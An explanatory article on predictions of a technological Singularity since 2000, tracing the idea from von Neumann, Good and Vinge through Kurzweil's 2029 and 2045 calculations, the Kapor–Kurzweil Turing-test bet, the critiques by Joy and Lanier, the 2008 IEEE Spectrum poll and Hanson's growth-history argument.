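# Predictions of a technological Singularity since 2000 and how they compared with events

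## What the Singularity means and how a forecast of it can be checked

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) drives technological change so fast that people can no longer foresee or follow it. The idea goes back to the 1950s. Since 2000, inventors, researchers and company executives have predicted when it will happen. In 2026, several executives announced that it had begun.

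Forecasts of the Singularity usually claim that machines will match people at intellectual work, that those machines will then speed up technological progress, and that the speed-up will be explosive. A forecaster can be right about one claim and wrong about the next, for example if machines match people but progress speeds up only a little.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "Singularity" comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir published by the American Mathematical Society. Von Neumann, a mathematician and one of the founders of modern computing, had died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology and of changes in human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as before.

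The sentence is weak evidence of what von Neumann thought, because it is Ulam's paraphrase, and Ulam (1957) described the first draft of the memoir as hasty and uncorrected in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The passage does not mention intelligent machines. *Can we survive technology*, von Neumann's 1955 essay, was not worried about them either, and traced a "rapidly maturing crisis" to a world that had become too small and too poorly organised for its own technology. Ulam also judged his friend's political forecasts, finding them mostly right about the approach and course of the Second World War but wrong about a calamity that von Neumann expected almost immediately after it.

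The British mathematician I. J. Good contributed the idea of an "intelligence explosion" driven by machines. Alan Turing had already suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as Muehlhauser (2012) noted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good developed his own version in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note of his reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, and published it in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build the first such machine before the year 2000 or so, according to extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, but nobody did.

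Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its standard form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described four possible routes: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. An acquaintance had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

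The event in that sentence is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which Vinge expected the Singularity to follow soon after. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but it also depended on the computing power of the human brain, which was disputed. At a workshop he cited from August 1992, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected that the shortfall might be as great as ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold gain takes about 15 years and a ten-billionfold gain about 50, so hardware would match the brain in about 2007 or 2042, depending on the estimate. Delays in software could push either date back. Most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own window.

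### Three meanings of the word

Vinge saw the Singularity mainly as a limit on foresight. He reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations ended in something they could not imagine. Good had described a mechanism, a loop in which machines build better machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later gave the word its most popular sense. He argued that technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to make the next, and predicted that this process would end with people merging with their machines by 2045. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) described that forecast as an extrapolation of exponential trends in several high-tech fields.

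Many writers treat these as one idea. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, objected that they support each other only in their mild forms. In their strong forms they conflict. Take someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and reads off the technology of 2099. That person contradicts Vinge, since the wall is supposed to block any such prediction. The same person contradicts Good, since machines that think at electronic speed should leave the old trend line far below them. (Yudkowsky also credited Vinge with coining the word, which overlooks Ulam.)

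Different evidence bears on each meaning. Vinge's would be confirmed if skilled forecasters, who once did clearly better than chance on questions a year or two ahead, lost that edge after superhuman machines appeared. Surprise alone would not confirm it, because people have always misjudged technology. If careful forecasts held up about as well as before, the Singularity in Vinge's sense would not have occurred. Vinge also said it would count against the whole idea if hardware performance leveled off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter reported in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that this had not happened, and that Moore's law had by then held for fifty years.

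Testing Good's loop requires evidence from inside AI laboratories. AI systems would have to do the research that produces their successors, and each round of improvement would have to come sooner, or be larger, than the one before. Yudkowsky compared the threshold to that of a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and below that ratio the process fades out. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three possible feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, the design of chips, or the production of chips. The software loop would probably come first, and it has the shortest delays, while chip production has to wait for new factories. Evidence that AI writes most of a laboratory's code would therefore not be enough to show that Good was right. If AI took over the research and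 progress stayed on its old trend, that would be strong evidence against him.

Kurzweil's meaning is the easiest to measure, at least in part, because anyone can plot the price of computation year by year and see whether it stays on the line. A lasting slowdown would refute him, but so would a sudden leap far above the line, which Good's argument implies. His forecast that people will merge with machines needs separate evidence, such as healthy people using brain implants to think better.

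### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Singularity" is also a mathematical term for a point at which a quantity stops having a finite value. A quantity x that grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to x, doubles at regular intervals but is still finite at any date. In hyperbolic growth, the rate is proportional to x squared, so the percentage growth rate rises as x rises, and x reaches infinity at a definite date.

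Suppose an exponential quantity and a hyperbolic one both start at x = 1 and grow at first by 5% a year. The exponential equation is dx/dt = 0.05x, and its solution is x = e^(0.05t), where t is the time in years. The hyperbolic equation is dx/dt = 0.05x², and its solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.05t). The denominator of that fraction reaches zero at 20 years, so x grows without limit as t approaches 20.

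| Year | Exponential x | Hyperbolic x | Hyperbolic growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 | 10% |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4 | 20% |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 | 100% |
| 20 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

The exponential quantity has grown about 2.7-fold by the time the hyperbolic one diverges. For the first five years, though, the two differ by less than 4%, so ordinary measurement errors could make them hard to tell apart.

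The hyperbolic quantity doubles in 10 years, then in 5, then in 2.5, and these intervals add up to 20 years. Yudkowsky made an argument with the same structure in 1996, which Hutter quotes. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Once AIs of human ability take over, a doubling still needs two years of work, but the AIs run on the computers they are improving, so they do that work faster after each doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and the whole infinite series adds up to four years.

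This result depends on each doubling taking the same amount of work. If each one takes twice as much work as the last, the researchers' added speed only offsets the added work, so every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential again. If the work rises by half each time, the intervals still shrink and the series ends after eight years. The dispute over an intelligence explosion is largely about how much the work grows with each doubling.

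Hutter defines a singularity strictly, as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, and thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent it. Growth would then have to slow eventually, but it could go a long way first, and he regards a planet converted into computers as a reasonable approximation to a singularity. Kurzweil's exponential curves, by contrast, have no special point, so a forecaster who uses such a curve has to choose a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and the predicted date depends on that choice.

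One famous hyperbolic forecast came due in November 2026. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years. The best fit had growth proportional to almost exactly the square of the population, and it reached infinity in late 2026. They gave the date as Friday, 13 November. The population scientist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the formula implied a doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, five years in 2016 and six months in late 2025. For the start of 2025 the formula gives about 96 billion people, while the true figure is a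 little over 8 billion.

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve's projections stayed relatively accurate for three decades, until about 1993. They then failed because people chose to have fewer children, which the equation had no term for. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek and thinks von Foerster, its lead author, expected society to control its population growth. Still, the curve fitted nineteen centuries of data and then thirty years of new data before it failed, which is a good reason to distrust any extrapolation whose author cannot say what keeps the growth going. The failure is a weaker objection to Good, who did offer a mechanism. Anyone who compared the curve with the census could see the failure more than thirty years before the predicted date.

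### The objections of the 1990s

Most of the standard objections to the Singularity are older than the forecasts of this century. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gathered replies to Vinge from scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers. One of them, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, wrote that every singularity becomes non-singular once one adds "a simple resistive term", and that such terms always exist. In the worked example, multiplying the growth in the hyperbolic equation by (1 − x/100) adds such a term and gives x a ceiling. x still doubles in about ten years, as before, but it passes 50 midway through year 21 and then flattens out towards 100. In the early years no one could tell this curve from the one that goes to infinity.

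Hanson's own objection was that each doubling takes more work than the last, because people make the easiest improvements first. He pointed out that average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century, but at a steady pace. Computers had made engineers far more productive for decades, but Moore's law had not sped up, because the engineers' tasks grew harder too. These examples make an explosion less likely, but they don't rule it out, because human brains still did the essential thinking in both cases, and Good's argument is about what happens when they no longer have to.

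The philosopher Max More was sure that AI would reach human level and expected progress to accelerate further once it did, but he doubted that an explosion would follow. He argued that a fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money, and work with slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before any gain in productivity showed. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His argument is strongest for anything that needs factories or clinical trials, and weaker for software, where an experiment can be over in hours.

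Others disputed that the Singularity would make the future unpredictable. Bostrom distinguished three meanings of the word (near-vertical progress, superintelligence and unpredictability) and asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, there would have been a Singularity that Vinge had misdescribed or no Singularity at all. He thought much would remain predictable, since a superintelligence would act on its values and its makers would have some influence over them. Hanson also saw no sharp limit to what could be foreseen, only a vision that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

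Alexander Chislenko, a writer on AI and the future, argued that forecasters pick whichever quantity is about to peak, because it is the one rising fastest. He wrote that they first watched the population explosion, then turned to energy use when population growth slowed, and to expansion into space when growth in energy use slowed too. They moved on to computer memory and speed before expansion into space had a chance to slow. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Chislenko was too early on computing, where the trend continued well past 1998, but his warning about how forecasters choose their trends still holds.

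### What makes a forecast checkable

Scoring a forecast requires an event, a date, a probability and a judge. Von Foerster's forecast had nearly all of these. It predicted a population size, gave a date with a margin of error, and was judged against counts that census offices made independently of the equation.

Vinge's forecast is harder to score. He gave dates, but he didn't clearly define the event. He remarked in the same essay that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test that existed at the time. If a person with a computer counts as a superhuman intelligence, which his third route seems to allow, the event had arguably happened before his window opened. He also gave no explicit probability, and "I'll be surprised" could mean that he thought the event had a 70% or a 95% chance of falling within the window.

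How badly a forecast failed depends on the probability the forecaster gave. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Good wrote only "more probable than not". His failed forecast scores about 0.30 if he meant 55%, only slightly worse than always answering 50%, but 0.81 if he meant 90%. A single miss is weak evidence about a cautious forecaster's accuracy, since events with a 55% chance fail to happen 45% of the time. Checking whether events that someone gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time takes many forecasts.

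A date on its own may not be a prediction. In 1998 Yudkowsky had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", but he explained that the date was a target. His actual guess was 2005 to 2030, the same as Vinge's. That window has four years left, and people have not yet agreed on a test for whether the Singularity has happened or on who should apply it.

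## Forecasts with dates, 2000 to 2007

The best-known date for the Singularity is 2045, which Kurzweil gave in a 2005 book after setting out the theory behind it in a 2001 essay. He also predicted that computers would match human intelligence by 2029, and has stood by both dates since, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) used that name for his claim that each generation of technology helps to make the next, with computers as his main example. He wrote in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers had workstations that worked out many of the details.

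Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers, from the machines of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of his own day. It showed how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his line bent upwards. The number of calculations doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. He called this double exponential growth because the growth rate was itself growing exponentially.

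Exponential growth usually stops when resources run out, as it does when rabbits fill a new habitat. Kurzweil accepted that this happens to any single technology, and expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, with a new technology taking over each time the old one neared its limit. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. Kurzweil had a better argument than von Foerster had for his curve, because he explained what keeps the growth going. His argument still rests on only four past transitions, which don't guarantee that the next technology will be ready in time.

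Kurzweil also built a small mathematical model in which W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V is the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumed that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, so dW/dt is proportional to W and W grows exponentially. To get faster than exponential growth, he added spending on computers, which also grows exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W, where k and g are constants, and its solution is a double exponential. The model does not account for Hanson's objection that each improvement takes more work than the last.

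In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) considered hyperbolic growth, dW/dt = W², but rejected it because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. His date for the Singularity therefore depends on a threshold that he chose.

Kurzweil believed that his law of accelerating returns covered the whole economy, but there it failed within a few years. He wrote in January 2001 that the underlying rate of economic growth would keep doubling about every decade. He gave the Federal Reserve's "speed limit" for US growth as 3.5% a year, so his forecast implied 7% by about 2011 and 14% by about 2021. Actual US growth since then has averaged roughly 2%. He also thought that share prices would triple if investors understood exponential growth, and that the market would rise strongly over the next several years as they came to understand it. US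 share prices fell in both 2001 and 2002. Computing can evidently improve very fast for decades without the rest of the economy speeding up in the same way, which is a problem for a forecast about technological change in general.

### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

Both dates start from an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. Kurzweil used three:

- Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, which detects edges and movement about ten million times a second. His robots needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the relevant part of the retina, which gives about 10^14 a second for the whole brain.
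- Lloyd Watts, who modelled the human auditory system, needed 10^11 calculations a second to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions that do this hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10^14.
- A simulation of 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum at the University of Texas took 10^8 calculations a second. For 10^11 neurons that comes to 10^15.

Kurzweil used a conservative figure of 10^16 calculations per second for one brain, and estimated that simulating every connection in detail would take 10^19. At 10^16 each, ten billion human brains would total 10^26. He thought the close agreement between the three estimates behind his 10^16 figure supported them. But each was scaled up from one small region that handles the senses or movement, so all three depend on the assumption that reasoning takes no more computation per neuron than seeing or hearing does.

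A personal computer in 2005 did a little over 10^9 calculations a second. Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second by 2025, and he brought this date forward to about 2020 by counting on specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers connected to the internet. He then added about a decade for the software and concluded that computers would pass for human by 2029.

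The calculation behind 2045 has four steps:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations a second.
2. The world spends $10^12 (a trillion dollars) a year on computing, which is 10^9 lots of $1,000. The computers made in a year can therefore do 10^17 × 10^9 = 10^26 calculations a second, as many as all human brains together.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26. The same spending now produces 10^26 × 10^9 = 10^35.
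4. Dividing 10^35 by humanity's 10^26 gives 10^9, so each year's new computers have a billion times the capacity of the human race.

Kurzweil set the date of the Singularity at 2045 because he expected a billionfold expansion of intelligence by then, which he considered profound. He did not count the second step as the Singularity because the expansion would still be too small.

The multiplication is correct, but the dates do not fit his own curve. Between the first step and the third, the computing power that $1,000 buys rises a billionfold. That takes about 30 doublings, and fitting them into roughly 13 years means one every five months. The formula that Kurzweil had fitted to his historical data in 2001 is slower:

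log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula implies a doubling every ten months in 2030 and every eight months in 2045. It reaches 10^17 in about 2026, well before the early 2030s, and does not reach 10^26 until late 2048. The book's appendix also has $1,000 buying 10^26 in about 2049. For 2045 itself, the formula gives a year's output of about 24 million times humanity's capacity, far short of a billion. A four-year gap matters little in a forecast forty years ahead. But it shows that 2045 is a judgement about roughly where the curve gets steep enough, although readers often take it for an exact result.

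### Which assumptions move the date

The doubling time matters most. The table holds it constant and starts from the 10^9 calculations per second that a personal computer performed in 2005.

| Doubling time | $1,000 buys one brain (10^16) | $1,000 buys the human race (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 months | 2021 | 2045 |
| 1 year | 2028 | 2061 |
| 18 months | 2040 | 2090 |
| 2 years | 2052 | 2118 |

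Kurzweil measured a doubling time of one year when he wrote, and if that rate stayed constant, the Singularity would arrive in 2061. He assumed that doublings would keep getting faster, which brings the date forward 16 years, to 2045. At the two-year doubling time he reported for the middle of the twentieth century, the Singularity would not arrive until the 22nd century.

Errors in the brain estimate change the forecast date less. Kurzweil calculated that if the brain needs a thousand times more computation than he thought, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. A millionfold error would delay it by 15 years and a billionfold error by 21. These delays are short only because he expected computing power to double faster and faster. If each doubling takes 18 months, the same errors would delay the Singularity by 15, 30 and 45 years.

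His choice of a billion as the threshold is harder to defend. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument, AI Impacts objects that he gave no reason why the events of the mid-2040s would count as a profound transformation but those of the early 2030s would not. A threshold of a million would bring the date forward by ten doublings, to about 2038 at the fastest rate in the table. AI Impacts also noticed that he compared the computers made in one year with the total capacity of human brains, when he should have counted all the computers in use. This mistake makes little difference, because if output nearly triples every year, as his formula implies for the 2040s, all the computers ever made add up to only about 1.6 times the latest year's production.

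The most questionable assumption is that computing power can stand in for intelligence. Kurzweil knew that fast hardware was not enough. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, first with scanners whose resolution doubled every year and then, by about 2030, with robots the size of blood cells that would map the brain from inside its capillaries. He allowed only a "decade longer" for this and, as AI Impacts pointed out, never worked out how long it would take in a way that could be compared with the hardware trend.

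He also described something close to Good's intelligence explosion. In the essay, a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's, invent ways to become even more intelligent. But he left this feedback out of his calculation of 2045, which only counts computers. Hardware could therefore reach 10^26 on schedule without an explosion in the pace of progress. The explosion could also come decades earlier, on hardware that Kurzweil thought far too weak, if AI took over AI research.

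### The bet on 2029

The claim about 2029 became a formal bet in 2002. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that encourages long-term thinking, made it the first of a series of public wagers called Long Bets. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet that none would. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group Kapor helped to found, if he wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

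Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing did not say how long the conversation should last or how expert the judge should be, so the two men had to settle this themselves. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules:

- Three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each of the four. That makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial, and a full session has at least three trials.
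- Everyone may invent a life story, and the people must try to seem as human as they can. The judges must not know them, even by reputation.
- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.
- A committee of three settles the details. Each bettor takes a seat or names someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third.

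The ranking makes the test hard to pass, even for a computer that imitates people perfectly. Suppose each judge, knowing that one of the four is a machine, picks one at random. Each judge then takes the computer for a human three times in four, so it fools at least two of the three judges in about 84% of trials. Its chance of passing the ranking is only a little better than even, because it has to finish level with or above two real people. It would therefore fail many trials by chance. The rules do not state whether one successful trial in a session is enough, so the committee's decision on that point could settle the bet.

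Kapor based his case on the knowledge people gain from having bodies, feelings and a lifetime of experience, much of which they never put into words. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning a quiz show, since both depend on recalling facts. He doubted that a machine could match human imagination when questioned by a determined judge. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil argued that research on reverse-engineering the brain was accelerating and would lead to programs that think as people do.

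Kurzweil has applied the strict version of the Turing test when judging claims that a computer passed. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a much easier version in 2014, Kurzweil published a transcript to show how poor its answers were, and he did not claim the money from his bet. He expected a long period of doubtful claims before a computer really passed.

### Joy and Lanier

The first prominent replies to Kurzweil, already known for his book on the same theme, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, came from two other technologists in 2000. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, thought Kurzweil was right about the technology and was alarmed by it. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he predicted that by 2030 people would mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is twenty doublings in thirty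 years, or one every 18 months, a slower trend than Kurzweil's. Joy feared above all that engineered germs, tiny machines and robots would be able to copy themselves, so that one mistake or one malicious person could do unlimited harm. He proposed that people give up the most dangerous lines of research.

Kurzweil objected to this remedy because he thought a ban on whole fields would leave them to the least responsible people, but he defended Joy's forecast. At one debate, a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that this was about right at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so a hundred years of progress would take only 25. He applied the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and another 40 in the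 first half of the third. If the rate rises smoothly, the same progress takes 30 years.

Joy's agreement adds little evidence for the forecast, because he took much of the argument from Kurzweil and Moravec and did not test it against his own data. His article mattered more for showing that a person could accept the timeline and still hope it would not come true.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, disputed the forecast itself. He granted that hardware was improving exponentially but thought that software was not. He considered large programs brittle and hard to change, and wrote in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that he saw "no evidence that Moore's Law is steep enough to outrun all these problems" without new ideas that no one could foresee. He asked whether software is unwieldy because people write it badly or because of its nature, and called this the most important question for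 the future of mankind if the Singularity scenarios had any credibility. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Jaron Lanier* recalled his joke that a "Planet of Help Desks" was more likely.

In a postscript that November, *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, he also criticized the curves. He doubted that fundamental intellectual achievement was inexorably speeding up, and suspected that believers had picked milestones that fit the curves. This objection is strongest against Kurzweil's lists of great inventions and evolutionary leaps, because whoever compiles such a list decides what goes on it, and weaker against the price of computation, which anyone can look up.

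Kurzweil replied at length in his 2005 book. He pointed out that speech-recognition software in 1985 cost $5,000, recognized 1,000 words, and needed three hours of training on the user's voice. By 2000, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words and needed five minutes of training. He also noted that between 1945 and 1985, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to solve one kind of equation by a factor of 300,000. He estimated that the productivity of software developers was doubling about every six years.

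That last figure supports Lanier more than Kurzweil. Over 24 years it means a sixteenfold gain, while hardware that doubles every year improves nearly 17-million-fold. The software of intelligence would have fallen far behind if people had to write it by hand. Kurzweil answered that they would copy it from the brain. Developers instead trained artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data. Computing power then made up for much of the programming that no one knew how to do, which Lanier had doubted it could. But the detailed brain scans that Kurzweil had relied on for his schedule played little part.

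### Other dates and the Singularity Summits

Moravec had made a similar forecast before Kurzweil, in a 1997 paper that Kurzweil quoted. Moravec expected fully intelligent machines within a few decades and cheap enough hardware in the 2020s. He wrote that the computing power available to individual AI and robotics programs had doubled every year since 1990 and would reach 500 million instructions a second by 1998. He estimated the brain's computing power at 10^14 instructions a second, 200,000 times as much. At one doubling a year, the gap would close in under 18 years, in about 2016, so Moravec was allowing for the trend to slow down.

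Others named a year as a goal. One was the "2005" on Yudkowsky's T-shirts, which passed without a Singularity in the same year Kurzweil's book came out. In 2006 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a talk arguing that a positive Singularity was possible within ten years "if we really, really try". It had not happened by 2016, but his forecast is nearly impossible to score because he could fairly answer that no one had tried hard enough. Kurzweil's dates have no such condition and are later than most. His date of 2045 is 15 years after the end of Vinge's window.

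Until 2006 people argued about these dates mainly in books, magazines and mailing lists. The first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University in May 2006, brought the argument to a live audience. The main organiser was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that Yudkowsky had helped to found in 2000, and the investor Peter Thiel was among the summit's backers. Kurzweil gave the main talk. Critics also spoke, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who was troubled that so few scientists were examining such claims seriously. The second summit, held over two days in San Francisco in September 2007, drew established AI researchers such as Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Peter Norvig of Google. Yudkowsky presented his distinction between the three meanings of "Singularity" there.

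The summits continued every year until 2012. They gave the forecasts a respectable setting and regular press coverage, and made it easier for academics to discuss the subject in public. They were a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed, because the organisers chose the speakers and most of the audience came because the idea interested them.

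## Panels, polls and rebuttals, 2008 to 2011

Between 2008 and 2011 an engineering magazine, the main scientific society for AI and the organisers of two conferences asked people outside the Singularity Summits what they expected. Most of the eminent engineers and scientists who answered were sceptical. Most attendees at a conference on human-level AI expected it by mid-century.

### The IEEE Spectrum poll

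*IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, devoted its June 2008 issue to the Singularity. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, the magazine's editor, Glenn Zorpette, rejected Kurzweil's claim that some people then alive would live indefinitely, "because we all know it's wrong". But he thought a conscious machine would eventually be built.

For a feature called "Tech Luminaries Address Singularity", IEEE Spectrum asked ten well-known people whether and when they expected the Singularity. Their comments appear in an abridged copy of the magazine's issue, *The Singularity* (2008). A biology blog's summary, also called *The Singularity* (2008), names the three who expected it within 70 years, or by 2078.

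| Respondent | When | Reason or comment |
|---|---|---|
| John Casti, modeller of complex systems | Within 70 years | The idea is scientifically and philosophically sound, and only the timing is open |
| Eric Hahn, software entrepreneur | Within 70 years | Machine intelligence is a great problem, but better health and education for people would achieve more |
| Jim Fruchterman, head of the social enterprise Benetech | Within 70 years | A major shift in the rate of technological change is plausible |
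| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Not in the next couple of centuries | Life and intelligence are far more complex than believers think |
| Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm Computing and Numenta | Never | Exponential growth runs out of resources, and intelligence depends on experience and training |
| T. J. Rodgers, founder of the chipmaker Cypress | Never | If such things existed, people would have seen one by now |
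| Steven Pinker, psychologist | Saw no reason to expect it | Imagining a future is no evidence for it, and processing power does not solve every problem |
| Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel | Not for a long time, if at all | Human evolution involved much more than intellect, including skilled hands |
| Gordon Bell, computer designer at Microsoft | No date within 70 years | Broadly agreed with the idea but could not see the steps that lead there |
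| Esther Dyson, technology investor | No date within 70 years | The singularity that interested her would come from biology |

The ten had several different events in mind. Casti meant the appearance of a new dominant species, and Fruchterman a change in the pace of technology. Hawkins meant machines that design better machines and soon become extremely intelligent, which is Good's intelligence explosion. He rejected that outright, and his answer of "never" could be mistaken for doubt about AI in general. But he expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly.

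Several of the reasons are weak. Rodgers's argument would apply equally to any invention that did not yet exist, and Moore admitted that he did not know why he held his view. Hawkins argued more convincingly that a machine that must learn from experience cannot become highly intelligent overnight. However, once one machine has learned something, its owner can copy the result to many others.

The editors picked the respondents, and a different selection could have changed the result. Adding Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec would have turned three believers out of ten into six out of thirteen. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, three believers would be compatible with a true share between about 7% and 65%. The poll does show that eminent people disagreed, and it records their arguments. It also shows that Gordon Moore did not accept the conclusion others drew from Moore's law. When the magazine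 put similar questions to another mixed group in 2017, the answers ranged from 2029 to "maybe many hundred years", as Crowder (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

The issue also included a chart, "Who's Who in the Singularity", which sorted well-known thinkers by their views but labelled them unreliably. Bostrom complained that it coloured him as a "true believer" who expected the event within 30 years. The chart also quoted him, correctly, as giving less than a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2033. Both could be true if he expected it between 2033 and 2038, but he had not said that.

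Two of the longer articles proposed abilities that others could test for. Rodney Brooks listed four that any general AI would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought building a machine with all four might take 10 years or 100, and strongly suspected that truly human-like AI would not arrive before 2030. He also expected the Singularity to be "a period, not an event".

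The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi suggested testing a machine for consciousness by asking it to describe a picture concisely. No program of 2008 came close to doing this. Ordinary software now can, but few people conclude that it is conscious. Their forecast that the task was hard was correct for some years, but the task turned out to be a poor test of consciousness.

### Arguments from the history of growth

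Robin Hanson, the economist who had collected replies to Vinge ten years earlier, began his forecast in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* with the whole history of economic growth rather than computer trends. He argued that growth had been fairly steady for very long periods and had then jumped to a much faster rate.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
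| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

For the hunting era, Hanson used population as a stand-in for output. It rose from about 10,000 to 4 million in two million years. By his figures, farming sped growth up about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold. Each change took less time than output had previously taken to double. He called these jumps singularities, meaning sudden departures from an old trend. People could still foresee and follow events on the other side of them.

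He then estimated that another jump of the same size would make the world economy double in "somewhere from a week to a month". His own figures give a different range, since fifteen years divided by 250 is about 22 days, and divided by 60 is about three months. Either would still be far faster than any doubling in economic history.

Hanson's dates are looser. If eras last for similar numbers of doublings, the industrial era was already due to end in 2008. He expected the next jump by about 2075 if the era lasts for 16 doublings, the number he gave for an earlier era in which animal brains grew, but six more doublings at 15 years each would take until 2098. The choice of comparison moves the date by most of a century, and there are only two well-documented jumps to learn from. Hanson conceded that people would be fools to expect all such patterns to continue, but thought it foolish to ignore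 them.

The pattern alone would be about as trustworthy as von Foerster's population curve, but Hanson's case is better because he also offered a cause. An improvement in one sector, such as manufacturing or energy, has a limited effect because each sector is a small part of the economy. Wages, however, make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and a machine that could replace people at most mental tasks would remove the labour shortage, the only one that affects every sector.

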